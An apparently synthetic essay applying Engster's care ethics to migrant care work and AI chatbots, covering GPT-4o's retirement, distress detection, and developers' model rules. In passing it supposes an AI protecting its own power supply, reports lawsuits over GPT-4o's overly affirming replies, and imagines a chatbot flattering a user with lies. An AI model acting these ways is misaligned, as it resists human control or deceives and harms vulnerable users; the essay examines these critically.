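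Greenswag is criticising Engster's later theory, which is neutral about democracy. Engster therefore can't reply by pointing out that his 2004 list of rights rules out sex discrimination and includes equal political participation. He can't include women's right to vote in the minimum when answering feminists if he omits it to seek the agreement of governments that deny women the vote.

If the minimum consists only of the three aims of care, women in a kingdom where only men may vote or hold office have everything they are owed as long as they are healthy, literate and well housed. Engster could predict that a government of men will eventually overlook something women need, which is close to his own reason for including participation in 2004. That is a good reason, but it makes women's right to participate depend on the prediction. A king who regularly asked women what they needed, and listened,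 might meet their needs without giving them any power.

Engster could make a better argument. His minimum can't be applied until someone decides how much care is enough, and in 2004 he left that decision to voters. If only men vote, men decide how much to support work that women mostly do, and women have no say in what counts as decent care. This would be wrong even if the men chose a generous amount. Equal participation therefore seems to belong in the minimum itself, because people need it to set the minimum.

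Tronto went further and thought care could succeed as a political ideal only in a liberal and pluralistic democracy. Engster answered that democracy doesn't guarantee care, because majorities can oppress minorities, and that people with rights can still be selfish. He is right, but this doesn't answer Greenswag, who can agree that voting isn't enough to end women's exploitation and still hold that women won't end it without political power.

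Engster would lose some support by adding participation, because the king might sign a declaration about food and schools but refuse one about votes. But the value of agreement across cultures depends on who has agreed. If the king and his ministers accept the thinner minimum on behalf of their culture, nobody has asked half its people whether they accept it.

### Who made people dependent

Marisol, a mother of two from a village in the Philippines, works in Milan as a live-in carer for a frail old man. Her mother looks after the children at home, and Marisol's wages pay for their food, school and medicine. The old man is clean, comfortable and well fed. By the three aims of care, this arrangement seems to work for everyone.

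Many women now cross borders to do care work. Kittay observed that some women have been able to give up their traditional role as carers only because other women have taken it over.

Greenswag also criticizes Engster for accepting people's existing relations of dependence without asking what produced them. She thinks his theory can overlook the influence of institutions, social norms and markets, both local and global, and can even make the resulting relations look natural. Robinson had earlier argued that the global order rests on structures that use differences between people to exclude and dominate some of them.

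Marisol's case illustrates the criticism. The old man would need care in any society, because people become frail with age. But he needn't have depended on a woman from another continent. That happened because wages were far higher in Italy than in her village, and because his sons regarded nursing as women's work. Perhaps her visa also ties her to one employer, so that she can't complain about her hours without risking her right to stay. Engster's argument begins with infancy, when dependence is unavoidable. Starting there makes it easy to treat all dependence as a fact of life, even though people have created much of it.

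One of Engster's economic principles is that jobs shouldn't systematically interfere with workers' ability to care. Marisol's job, several thousand miles from her children, plainly does, so on his full theory the arrangement isn't a success after all. It is harder to decide who must put it right. On his account, the Philippine government has to make sure that the children have care, and Italy is only a second line of help. This treats Italy as a bystander who happens to be well placed to help, even though Italian families benefit from Marisol's absence from home and Italy's government writes the rules for her visa.

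Calling the theory a minimum doesn't solve this problem. Even if egalitarians added fair wages or a fairer division of care between women and men, the theory would still assign responsibility for the minimum itself to the wrong party. Engster would have to change the minimum, or at least the rule about who provides it.

Engster could take the change from his own account of animals, which holds that people who make a creature dependent on them take on a duty to care for it. If Italy recruits mothers from abroad, and their families come to rely on the money they send, Italy should share the first responsibility for those families. It might let the children come too, or require employers to pay for long visits home. This would make the theory fairer without adding much to the list of things people are owed, so it shouldn't much reduce agreement across cultures, although governments that employ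 many migrant carers might object.

Even then, the theory would answer only part of Greenswag's criticism. If Italy met all the needs it had helped to create, it would have done its duty, and Engster would have no reason of this kind to condemn the system that brought Marisol there, even if she would have stayed home had she found decent work. She might want to change that system herself, but as a foreigner she can't vote for the parliament that writes her visa rules, and her vote in the Philippines won't change them. Engster's 2004 right to equal participation belongs to "all adults", but that doesn't settle whether Marisol should be able to use it in the country where she works.

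## Who is bound when people depend on an AI system

Engster's argument from consistency relies on the fact that everyone who might owe Marisol's family something was once a baby who needed feeding. People now also turn to AI chatbots for advice and company, but chatbots never needed that kind of care. If someone comes to depend on a chatbot, the chatbot may have no duty toward that person under this argument, and the duty would have to belong to somebody else.

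In 2026 the polling company Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab ran an online survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Among those with an AI companion, almost half of the Australians rated the relationship as high quality, but only 12% of the Poles did.

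These figures show how many young people use AI, not how many depend on it. About 93% of them had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion must have had a human friend too. Young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others, but Gallup couldn't tell whether loneliness had led them to AI or AI had affected their social lives. A teenager with nobody else to talk to may well depend on a chatbot, but the survey doesn't show how many such teenagers there are.

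### Where the five steps fail

Engster wrote his five steps about human beings, so applying them to a machine extends his argument. Suppose an elderly widower falls in his kitchen and tells the chatbot on his phone, which can make calls, that he can't get up. If a neighbour had heard him instead, Engster would say she had to call an ambulance.

Engster's evidence for step 1 is what people do every day, such as eating and avoiding pain. A chatbot doesn't eat and may have no pain to avoid. A more independent AI system might protect its power supply so that it can finish its work, and one could say it treats its own survival as good. This is much weaker evidence than a baby's crying, but perhaps it is enough to continue the argument.

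The chatbot easily satisfies step 2, because it depends on people more completely than almost any adult does. Engineers built it, and it would soon stop working if nobody supplied electricity or repaired the computers it runs on.

The argument fails at step 3, because the chatbot has never called on anyone to meet a need of its own. It may ask for a password or a clearer question, but only to do what the user wants. It can also produce the words of a plea. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it had an older model, GPT-4o, write its own eulogy. But a eulogy written on request is not a claim to survival, just as an actor's scripted cry for help is not a real request for rescue.

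Step 4 adds a smaller problem. People appeal to the principle that capable *human beings* ought to help those in need, so even a machine that appealed to it would commit only human beings to helping. Engster could easily change the wording to "capable agents."

By step 5, the chatbot has made no earlier claim that it could contradict, so it can leave the widower on the floor without hypocrisy. Martin, the man who pays for everything, found it hard to say that people who stepped over him in the street would do nothing wrong, but a chatbot can quite easily say the same of people who ignore it.

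Training a system to demand help for itself would be a poor way to repair the argument. The system's maker could also free it from any duty by training it never to ask for anything, and the widower's claim to an ambulance shouldn't depend on that choice.

### Kornai's argument from agency

Gewirth's original argument might reach further than Engster's. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, applies it to artificial general intelligence, by which he means machines at least as capable as humans of reasoning and acting voluntarily for a purpose. If a burglar has to accept Gewirth's principle because he acts for a purpose, so does a machine with purposes of its own. Kornai hopes to show that no reasoning machine can escape the principle, just as no machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, however clever it is and whatever its goals.

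Kornai's conclusion holds only if someone can turn Gewirth's argument into a formally verified proof. The 2019 reconstruction in Isabelle/HOL is a step toward this, but a valid proof doesn't establish that its premises are true of a particular machine. Kornai also worries that a machine might not recognise human beings as agents, or might contradict itself and keep acting anyway, as people often do. On the second worry, he suggests that machines that respect the principle may be fitter than machines that don't, and may restrain them, though he admits this is speculative.

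His criteria for agency are also rather easy to meet. In his view, any machine that meets the standard technical definition of nondeterministic computation, roughly a program that chooses among several permitted next steps, has the essential features of an agent. By that standard, a program that solves a puzzle by trying out moves might have a duty to respect our rights.

Kornai's argument requires only that an agent have purposes, which a machine might have. Engster's requires a history of dependency instead, and this change of premise excludes artificial agents as possible carers.

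This drawback is smaller than it looks, because Kornai expects to establish only a rule against doing harm, not that machines must work for the benefit of humankind. A chatbot that followed his rule wouldn't make the widower fall, but it could still leave him on the floor, since only Gewirth's disputed duty to help would require it to call anyone.

### A duty that needs no childhood

A natural duty to meet need is a better basis for binding the chatbot, since it doesn't depend on anyone's past, and a phone call takes the chatbot almost no effort. Goodin's principle of protecting the vulnerable supports the same conclusion. Engster's 2019 argument also concerns vulnerability, but it helps less because it starts from the vulnerability of the person who would provide the care. An AI system is vulnerable in that someone can switch it off, but for the argument to apply, the system would also have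 to think that others ought to prevent this.

However, only moral agents have natural duties, and it is unclear whether any AI system is a moral agent. Failing in a duty warrants blame, but if the chatbot does nothing, the widower's daughter will probably complain to the company, and it is hard to see what she would gain by blaming the software. This could change if later systems can understand moral reasons and answer for what they do.

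The people behind the system have duties on any of these accounts. Kornai himself says that machines unable to override their own compulsions are instruments, and that responsibility for them lies "entirely with their creator". He adds that people can't escape responsibility by making an instrument to do their dirty work. Presumably they can't escape a duty to help that way either.

### The people who create the dependency

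The engineers and managers who make a chatbot were all infants once, so Engster's five steps apply to them. But his general duty covers only direct help, and adjusting a model for millions of users is less direct, more like a carpenter building houses for sale than mending her neighbour's roof.

Engster's account of self-assumed duties fits better. He wrote it about animals and doesn't extend it to chatbot users in that article. The extension seems modest, since it would be odd if people could owe more to a cat they had adopted than to a person they had made dependent on them.

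Engster's division of responsibility for factory farms needs more adjustment to fit AI systems, because it ranks consumers second in responsibility, and a chatbot's consumers are the people who depend on it. A business that builds a companion app on another company's model is a better candidate for that position.

Adults choose to use chatbots, whereas hens do not choose to be caged, and that choice partly excuses the company that makes the chatbot. A fifteen-year-old's choice excuses it less. If a man becomes attached to his spreadsheet program, its makers owe him nothing on that ground, because they did nothing to cause the attachment. But a company that makes a chatbot warm, always available and able to remember last month's troubles can expect some users to rely on it, and can find out whether they do. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) suggests estimating attachment from signs such as sustained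 daily use, without inspecting what people write.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been the default model in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI gave no notice period and that users lost the older models as soon as their accounts got GPT-5. Many protested online under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought GPT-4o back for paying users and promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement. He told Platformer that the company had "screwed some things up", though he thought very few users had intense relationships with a model.

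OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, fifteen days after announcing the decision. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, that people could now adjust the warmth of newer models, and that it wanted to focus on the models most people use. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put the 0.1% at about 100,000 people.

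It is hard to know how many users depended on GPT-4o in Engster's sense. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the August protest and found that about 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion and 13% described relying on it for things like work. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust and the continuity of a relationship, the most common reason.

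Both studies cover people who joined a campaign, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. The studies are good evidence of attachment but weak evidence of need. A woman who has nobody else to talk to, and who stops eating and sleeping when the model is withdrawn, has a claim to care, but someone who misses GPT-4o as he would miss a cancelled television series does not. A clinical psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users might grieve as they would for a friend, because they were losing "their support system".

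Keeping the model could also have harmed people. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) records eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming responses contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The Decoder reports that a support group had compiled roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. According to To Vima, Altman acknowledged that some users loved the model and that it was harming others.

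The principle about creating dependency requires a company to meet the need it helped to create, but it can't require the company to supply the same product for ever. The lonely woman needs company and relief from her distress, and GPT-4o was only one way of providing these, possibly a bad one. Her position is a little like that of a patient whose doctor has prescribed sleeping pills for years. The doctor shouldn't prescribe them indefinitely or stop them overnight. *The GPT-4o Shock* similarly recommends gradual changes to chatbots, clear schedules and a short period in which the old and new models are both available.

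By this standard, OpenAI wronged some of its users in August 2025, if any of them relied on GPT-4o as that woman did. It did better in February, when it gave fifteen days' notice, but that isn't much for someone who talks to a chatbot every night. It could evidently have given more. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, seven weeks after ordinary users lost it.

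### Whether a company can be committed to anyone

It seems natural to say that OpenAI, rather than its employees, owed those users more notice. *Care for a Profit?* (2022), an article about nurseries and homes for the elderly, explains why this can be right. We usually forgive a care worker who leaves for another job, but we don't so easily forgive a care home that abandons its residents. The commitment to go on caring therefore has to come from the organisation, which acts through its staff, just as a university department teaches through its professors.

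Engster's argument from consistency doesn't apply directly to a company, because a company was never an infant who needed care. The self-assumed duty can apply, because it depends on what the company has done. For the same reason, this duty might one day apply to an AI system that chose to make people dependent on it and could recognise their needs as worth meeting.

*Care for a Profit?* also argues that for-profit companies are built to avoid the commitment that care requires. Being committed to someone means being ready to care for her in many possible futures, including ones in which the carer gains nothing. A nursery, for instance, needs spare staff in case a sick baby wants to be held all day, even if on most days no baby does. A for-profit nursery always has a reason to cut those staff, and will keep them only while it is profitable. The article argues that government funding and a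 cap on profits wouldn't solve the problem, because officials can't easily observe a caring relationship or force one to develop.

The objection seems even stronger for chatbots, which the article doesn't discuss. A nurse who is fond of her patients can soften the effects of her employer's interest in profit, but chatbot users usually don't deal with an employee who could do the same. When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025, it did so only for paying users.

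But the objection applies only where people need an organisation for a meaningful relationship. The article accepts that doctors may work for profit because they provide a service, and suggests that something is more like a service the less it matters who provides it. Much of what Engster's minimum requires is a service in this sense. An ambulance is just as useful to the widower whoever calls it. Even if laws can't require devotion, they can also require specific things, such as three months' notice before a company withdraws a companion.

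A non-profit with too few computers might also have dropped GPT-4o to concentrate on the models most people used. *Care for a Profit?* answers a similar worry by saying that when a charity runs out of money, something outside its values prevents it from caring, whereas a company's own purpose prevents it. This is a reason to trust the charity more in advance, though that doesn't help users once the service closes. The objection is a good reason not to rely on companies' goodwill, but it doesn't release companies from duties they have taken on.

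### What is left for the state

The state can set the notice period and enforce it. In Engster's theory the state is also the caregiver of last resort, so it should help people whom the company fails. But the company's duty should come first. Otherwise a company could attract lonely customers, drop them when they became expensive and leave taxpayers to look after them.

The state owed some of these people help before they ever used a chatbot. Gallup looked at young people who had none of the kinds of friendship it studied, and Gault reports that they stood out for having no trusted adult outside the family. A youth worker would probably help them more than a longer notice period.

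Lai describes earlier research on the closure of Soulmate, a companion app. Some users tried to recreate their companion on another service, while others grieved for it as though it had died. A company that has closed can't help its users through the change, so the state would have to. It could require companies that sell companionship to set aside money for this in advance, much as governments often make mining companies pay a deposit toward restoring the land.

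## The three aims as a minimum standard for AI with millions of users

A state can set a notice period for companion apps fairly easily, but it is harder to say how a chatbot should treat people in the meantime. Engster's three aims are one possible standard because they are short and people can accept them without agreeing about much else. Before using them, someone would have to work out what the aims require of a system that can't cook, carry or bandage but may talk to 100 million people.

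### From aims to requirements

A chatbot can't feed a hungry woman, but it can direct her to a food bank. It can also mislead her by sending her to one that closed last year or wrongly telling her that she doesn't qualify. A minimum standard for chatbots will therefore mostly require them not to hinder people from getting help, and to offer a little help when doing so takes almost no effort. The company that runs the chatbot would have to meet these requirements, and an outside tester could check whether it does.

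| Aim | Requirement | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Basic needs | Never obstruct access to food, shelter, medicine or emergency help, and say where to find it when someone urgently needs it | Testers pose as people in need, in many languages and in apps with other purposes, and count the wrong or missing directions |
| Basic capabilities | Don't leave learners less able than they would have been without the system | A randomised trial that ends with a test taken without AI |
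| Relief from pain | Respond to signs of acute distress and don't make the distress worse | Clinicians grade replies to a mixture of open pleas, faint hints and false alarms |

Suppose a tenant comes home at eleven at night and finds her landlord has changed the locks. She writes to the chatbot on the letting agency's website, which is there to book viewings. If it keeps offering her viewings, she may waste an hour she could have spent ringing the council. The chatbot only has to tell her that it can't help and who might. If the agency has instructed it to tell locked-out tenants to wait until Monday, the agency is obstructing them from getting help.

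Engster's limits on the burden a helper must bear do little to reduce a chatbot's duties, because a chatbot risks nothing by giving out a phone number. His other condition keeps the requirements small, since it gives people a claim only to help with what they can't reasonably manage alone. The chatbot doesn't have to plan a healthy man's dinners, though he may welcome the help.

The requirement about capabilities also needs a limit. If an app gives Luis's daughter every answer while she is learning to add, she may never learn. An accountant who uses the same app to add up invoices already knows how to add. Making him practise would be paternalistic, because he is an adult who has decided how to spend his time, though one could argue for it on the grounds that Engster's aims include keeping capabilities as well as developing them. It seems best to apply the requirement to all children and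 to adults who are trying to learn.

The word "acute" avoids the unsettled question of whether Engster's theory covers ordinary heartbreak. Someone who can't stop shaking, or who writes that his family would be better off without him, counts as suffering under any interpretation of the theory.

### What developers' own rules contain

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for their models that already include much of this minimum. Anthropic's are in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, which the company uses to train its model, Claude. Businesses that build on Claude can restrict it to their own subject, with some exceptions. One exception, quoted in *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness*, is that Claude should always "refer users to relevant emergency services or provide basic safety information" when a life is at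 risk. Claude should also tell people what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. The locked-out tenant would learn that she was asking in the wrong place, but not necessarily where to go instead.

On capabilities, Askell and colleagues distinguish kinds of reliance by whether the person would endorse them on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve needs different help. This distinction is similar to the one between the accountant and Luis's daughter, except that the daughter is six and can't be expected to know what she would endorse.

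Anthropic also wants Claude to attend to users' long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest", and it warns against one obvious way of writing the requirement about distress. If Claude were trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, even when this didn't serve the person, it might learn that it is the kind of entity that puts covering itself first. Anthropic offers this prediction as its present understanding, but the same fault is familiar in human institutions, such as when a receptionist reads out the complaints procedure to someone in tears.

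OpenAI rewrote its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company organises its guidance around underlying values, one of which is care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on. This definition is much broader than Engster's, because a carefully checked spreadsheet would count as care, and it doesn't include a list of needs.

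Another of OpenAI's values, human agency, comes closer to Engster's second aim. It means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, not just avoiding harm to that ability. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Who makes the change matters a good deal for a minimum standard. An adult who wants answers without explanations can reasonably switch the explanations off. But a homework app that switches them off for a million children is giving up something that belongs to the children, even if they prefer it that way.

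The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as an account of good character. OpenAI removed a section telling the model to love humanity as part of a cut to its guidance on style, and Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a style. Engster defines care by what a carer does, so a tester can apply his minimum standard, for example by checking whether the tenant got the council's number, without deciding whether software can love anyone.

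Both companies' rules add much to the three aims. Anthropic ranks support for human oversight of AI above everything else, and both companies ask for honesty. The rules are weaker on results. A conversation can seem respectful and helpful throughout and still leave a pupil worse at algebra, and rules about conduct don't establish how many such cases are acceptable.

Written rules can be turned into tests, however. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes evaluations that OpenAI built to measure how well models follow the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach nothing about hard cases. A test made of such examples would be too easy to pass. Constantin notes that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

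### Distress and health

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that was 1.2 million people. About 0.07%, or 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

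These estimates are based on what people type, so they miss a man who has decided to kill himself but asks only about train times, and they may wrongly include a worried sister or a crime novelist. They are also sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's method wrongly counted one in every thousand of its other users, those mistakes would account for about 800,000 of the 1.2 million. The true figure could be much lower or higher, but a company with 800 million users can safely assume that many of them are in danger.

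OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model earlier that month. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company says it worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced the share of replies falling short of its standards by 65 to 80%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the update with the 15 August version. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of replies following the company's rules rose from 77% to 91% on prompts about suicide, and from 27% to 92% on prompts about psychosis.

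The improvement on psychosis is very large, and it implies that the default model in August failed this test nearly three times in four. On suicide, 9% of replies still broke the rules. If 1.2 million people each had one conversation like those in the test every week, about 108,000 of them would get a poor reply. This is only a rough indication, because the test conversations may well be harder than most real ones, but even a fairly low failure rate can leave a great many people without help.

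OpenAI wrote the rules and the test, and also graded the results. An outside organisation was much less satisfied with a later product. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that Common Sense Media tested the chatbot extensively and found that it failed in five key areas. The two results concern different products a year apart, so they don't contradict each other, but they are a good reason to have someone other than the developer test whether a product meets a minimum standard.

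Basic medical care, one of the needs on Engster's list, has a more detailed measure called HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025 (Arora et al., 2025). It consists of 5,000 conversations about health. For each one, physicians wrote criteria for a good reply, such as telling someone with certain symptoms to call an ambulance, and gave each criterion a number of points. The 262 physicians had practised in 60 countries and wrote more than 48,000 criteria in total. A language model checks each reply against the criteria. When HealthBench was released, OpenAI's o3 model scored 60% and the older GPT-4o scored 32%.

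An average like this is the wrong way to check a minimum standard, because a model could earn most of its points with excellent replies about vitamins and sore knees and still tell a man with chest pain to lie down. HealthBench includes a group of conversations about emergencies, and a tester checking the first requirement should look at the worst replies in that group.

### Skills

Researchers have already run trials of roughly the kind needed to test the requirement about learners, vague as it may sound. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics in one of three ways. Some pupils had only their notes and textbooks. Others also had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had a version that gave hints based on teachers' advice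 and avoided giving the answer.

During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% better than those with only books, and pupils with the tutoring version scored 127% better. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had used only books, while those who had used the tutoring version did about as well.

Numeracy is one of Engster's basic capabilities, so the ordinary chatbot failed the requirement in this trial and the tutoring version met it. A developer can therefore meet the requirement by changing how the system helps, without refusing to help. The pupils who did worse didn't think they had learned less, so they would probably have endorsed the chatbot that set them back. This is a problem for anyone who, like Kittay, would let the recipient's endorsement settle whether care was good.

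Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among adults. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a code library they didn't know, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The assistant didn't make them significantly faster. Participants who asked it for explanations tended to do better than those who let it write the code, but participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with.

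The minimum wouldn't protect these programmers, because using a code library isn't a basic capability. That seems right for a minimum, although an employer might care a lot about that skill. Both studies also tested people soon after they first saw the material, so they show that AI can stop people from gaining a skill. Testing whether adults lose skills they have had for years would take much longer trials.

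### A detector that is right 95% of the time

A system must detect distress before it can respond to it, and at this scale even a good detector's alarms are usually false. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 0.15%, or 150,000, are at risk of suicide. A program reads everyone's messages and correctly classifies 95% of those at risk and 95% of everyone else.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
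|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 142,500 | 4,992,500 | 5,135,000 |
| Not flagged | 7,500 | 94,857,500 | 94,865,000 |
| Total | 150,000 | 99,850,000 | 100,000,000 |

The program flags 95% of the 150,000 people at risk, but only 142,500 of its 5,135,000 flags are correct, or about 2.8%. For each person it correctly flags, it flags about 35 who aren't at risk. This happens because it also flags 5% of the people who aren't at risk, and they vastly outnumber those who are.

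Whether this matters depends on what the company does with a flag. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged person is really at risk, *B* the good a response does to such a person, and *H* the harm it does to someone who isn't at risk. On average the response does more good than harm if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*.

With *p* at 2.8%, the benefit has to be more than 35 times the harm.

A light response passes easily. The chatbot might ask whether the person is thinking about suicide and mention a helpline. Someone who was only complaining about his tax return will be briefly puzzled, but someone at risk may call the number and survive. Sending the police is very different, because the company would be sending officers to about five million people who were in no danger, some of them in countries where attempting suicide is still a crime. People at risk might also hear about this and stop telling the chatbot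 anything, a loss that the formula doesn't include.

The answers to the light response also help tell the two groups apart. Suppose they do this as well as the program did, and that the errors are unrelated. Then 135,375 people at risk remain, along with 249,625 others, so about 35% of the remaining flags are correct. A further question of the same quality would raise this to 91%. But each step also misses some people who need help. After all three steps the system has missed about 21,400 of the 150,000, compared with 7,500 after the first. In practice, the errors won't be entirely unrelated. A novelist whose notes set off the program may well be wrongly flagged by the next question too, and someone determined to die may say he is fine.

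A better detector would help, but for half its flags to be correct, it could flag only about one in 700 people who aren't at risk, instead of one in 20.

OpenAI has described several responses to users in distress, some more serious than others. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), it began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, which the company said applied its safety guidelines more consistently. A user might hardly notice this, so a mistaken flag does little harm. The company also planned to make emergency services easier to reach and to let people add trusted contacts. Alerting a contact is more serious, since a false alarm may frighten that person. But if the user chose the contact beforehand for this purpose, an alert at least follows a wish she once expressed, which makes it less paternalistic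 than calling the police.

The sister who keeps visiting her depressed brother against his wishes has a better case for persisting than a company that acts only on a detector's flag. She has known him all his life and can see that he hasn't washed. The company knows much less about the person, and in 97 cases out of 100 it would be overriding someone's wishes to prevent a danger that doesn't exist. OpenAI's new Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. In its example, the model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it.

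The third requirement should therefore call for a light response to every flag and rule out a heavy response based on a flag alone. But if a user writes that she has just swallowed a bottle of pills, *p* is close to one, and a system able to call an ambulance should do so, as a neighbour would. Light responses can also become heavy through repetition. A widower who mentions his late wife every evening and gets a helpline number each time may reasonably conclude that he should stop mentioning her.

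### Collins's principle and the tireless helper

Stephanie Collins's dependency principle is a natural rival to Engster's minimum. Her principle puts responsibility on whoever is well or best placed to meet someone's important interests. In *The Core of Care Ethics* (2015), she sums up care ethics in the slogan "dependency relationships generate responsibilities".

Tiredness limits how much the principle demands of human beings. A neighbour who drives a child to church on Sunday has a reason to refuse another favour on Monday. A chatbot is available at all hours, can talk to millions of people at once, and has no children to care for. It can help with almost no burden wherever words or information would serve an important interest. Taken literally, the principle would require it to suggest evening classes, ask about people's marriages and remind them to ring their mothers, since all of these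 matter to people and mentioning them takes it no effort.

Collins has two good replies. One is that people also have an important interest in being left alone, so constant advice wouldn't serve them. The other is that a chatbot often isn't the one *best* placed to help. It can suggest that a lonely man join a choir, but a neighbour who sings in it can take him along. A system that followed Collins's principle sensibly would often refer people to someone else, and it would also do much that Engster's minimum doesn't require, such as clearly explaining a frightened tenant's lease to her.

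The replies make Collins's principle more attractive but harder to check. A tester would have to decide which of a user's interests were important, whether the interest in privacy outweighed them, and who else might have helped. People from different cultures could agree that important interests matter but disagree about whether religious observance is one. Engster's short list avoids most of these problems. Collins's principle may well be a better guide for a thoughtful person or for a developer's general aims, but a regulator who has to tell a company that it has failed needs a narrower standard.

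### The 6-Pack of Care

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green, director of research at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, have taken care ethics in another direction. RadicalxChange's *Civic AI Launches at Oxford* (2026) lists the six principles of their "6-Pack of Care": attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis. Tang and Green drew the principles from Tronto, whose four phases of care match the first four. Tronto later added a fifth phase, "caring with", and Tang's *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* pairs it with solidarity.

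Symbiosis is Tang and Green's own addition and the most unusual of the six. The University of Oxford's *Civic AI* explains it as AI that exists "of, by, and for" communities and has a built-in sense of "enoughness", rather than always extracting more. Tang and Green want many small systems instead of one that governs everyone. They call these systems *kami*, after the idea of a spirit that belongs to a place. According to The Living Library's *Civic AI*, a community should be able to own, inspect, correct and switch off its *kami*.

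Tang (2026) illustrates the approach with a campaign in Taiwan against scam advertisements that impersonated real people. Citizens deliberated with the help of AI and produced recommendations. Among them, 85% supported the core recommendations, and the rest said they could live with them. Within a year, these advertisements had fallen by 94%. Tang credits the fall to giving people a voice rather than to a smarter filter. The agreement is impressive, but the drop in advertisements is weaker evidence for the method, because the recommendations were also meant to be enforceable. Perhaps the same rules would have worked as well if a minister had written them alone.

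A process like this can reveal needs that nobody had listed. If the old people in a village can't get to the clinic because the bus leaves too early, they will say so at a meeting, whereas a tester with a thousand prepared conversations may never think of buses. Communities can also decide the details of the six principles according to their own customs, which should help with agreement across cultures. But the process only works if citizens have time to take part and governments let them, and a king who denies women the vote is unlikely to let a village switch off its AI.

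The more serious weakness is that a fair-sounding process can produce a bad result. A town's residents might agree, after attentive and responsive discussion, that their kami shouldn't tell undocumented farm workers where the clinic is. Tang and Green could object that this betrays solidarity, and they would probably be right, but the residents may have a different idea of who belongs to the community. Engster's first requirement rules out the decision directly because it would obstruct people's access to medicine.

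In 2004, Engster argued that majorities may decide how to meet basic rights but not whether to meet them. The same limit would work here. Communities could choose the language, manners and further purposes of their systems, as long as every system met the three requirements. The 6-Pack would add much that this minimum lacks, including some say for users over how a system treats them. It is less suited to being the minimum for a chatbot with 100 million users, partly because Tang and Green would prefer that no such chatbot existed.

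### What the minimum leaves out

A chatbot could meet all three requirements while routinely lying to its users. For example, it could flatter Darwall's novelist into believing for years that his book was selling well, and he would still be fed, literate and cheerful. Lies about a dose of medicine or the address of a shelter would violate the first requirement, but only because of their effects. Most people think that deceiving someone wrongs him even when it does him no harm, and Anthropic and OpenAI both agree.

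The standard leaves out fairness because Engster is concerned with everyone having enough. A system that handles distress adequately in Swahili and superbly in English meets the standard, since nobody falls below the minimum, though a Kenyan who pays the same subscription for the Swahili version might fairly complain. Testers should at least report results for each language separately, because an average can hide a group that does fall below the minimum. A system that answers correctly 91% of the time overall could be correct 95% of the time in the languages most of its users speak and 60% of the time in another.

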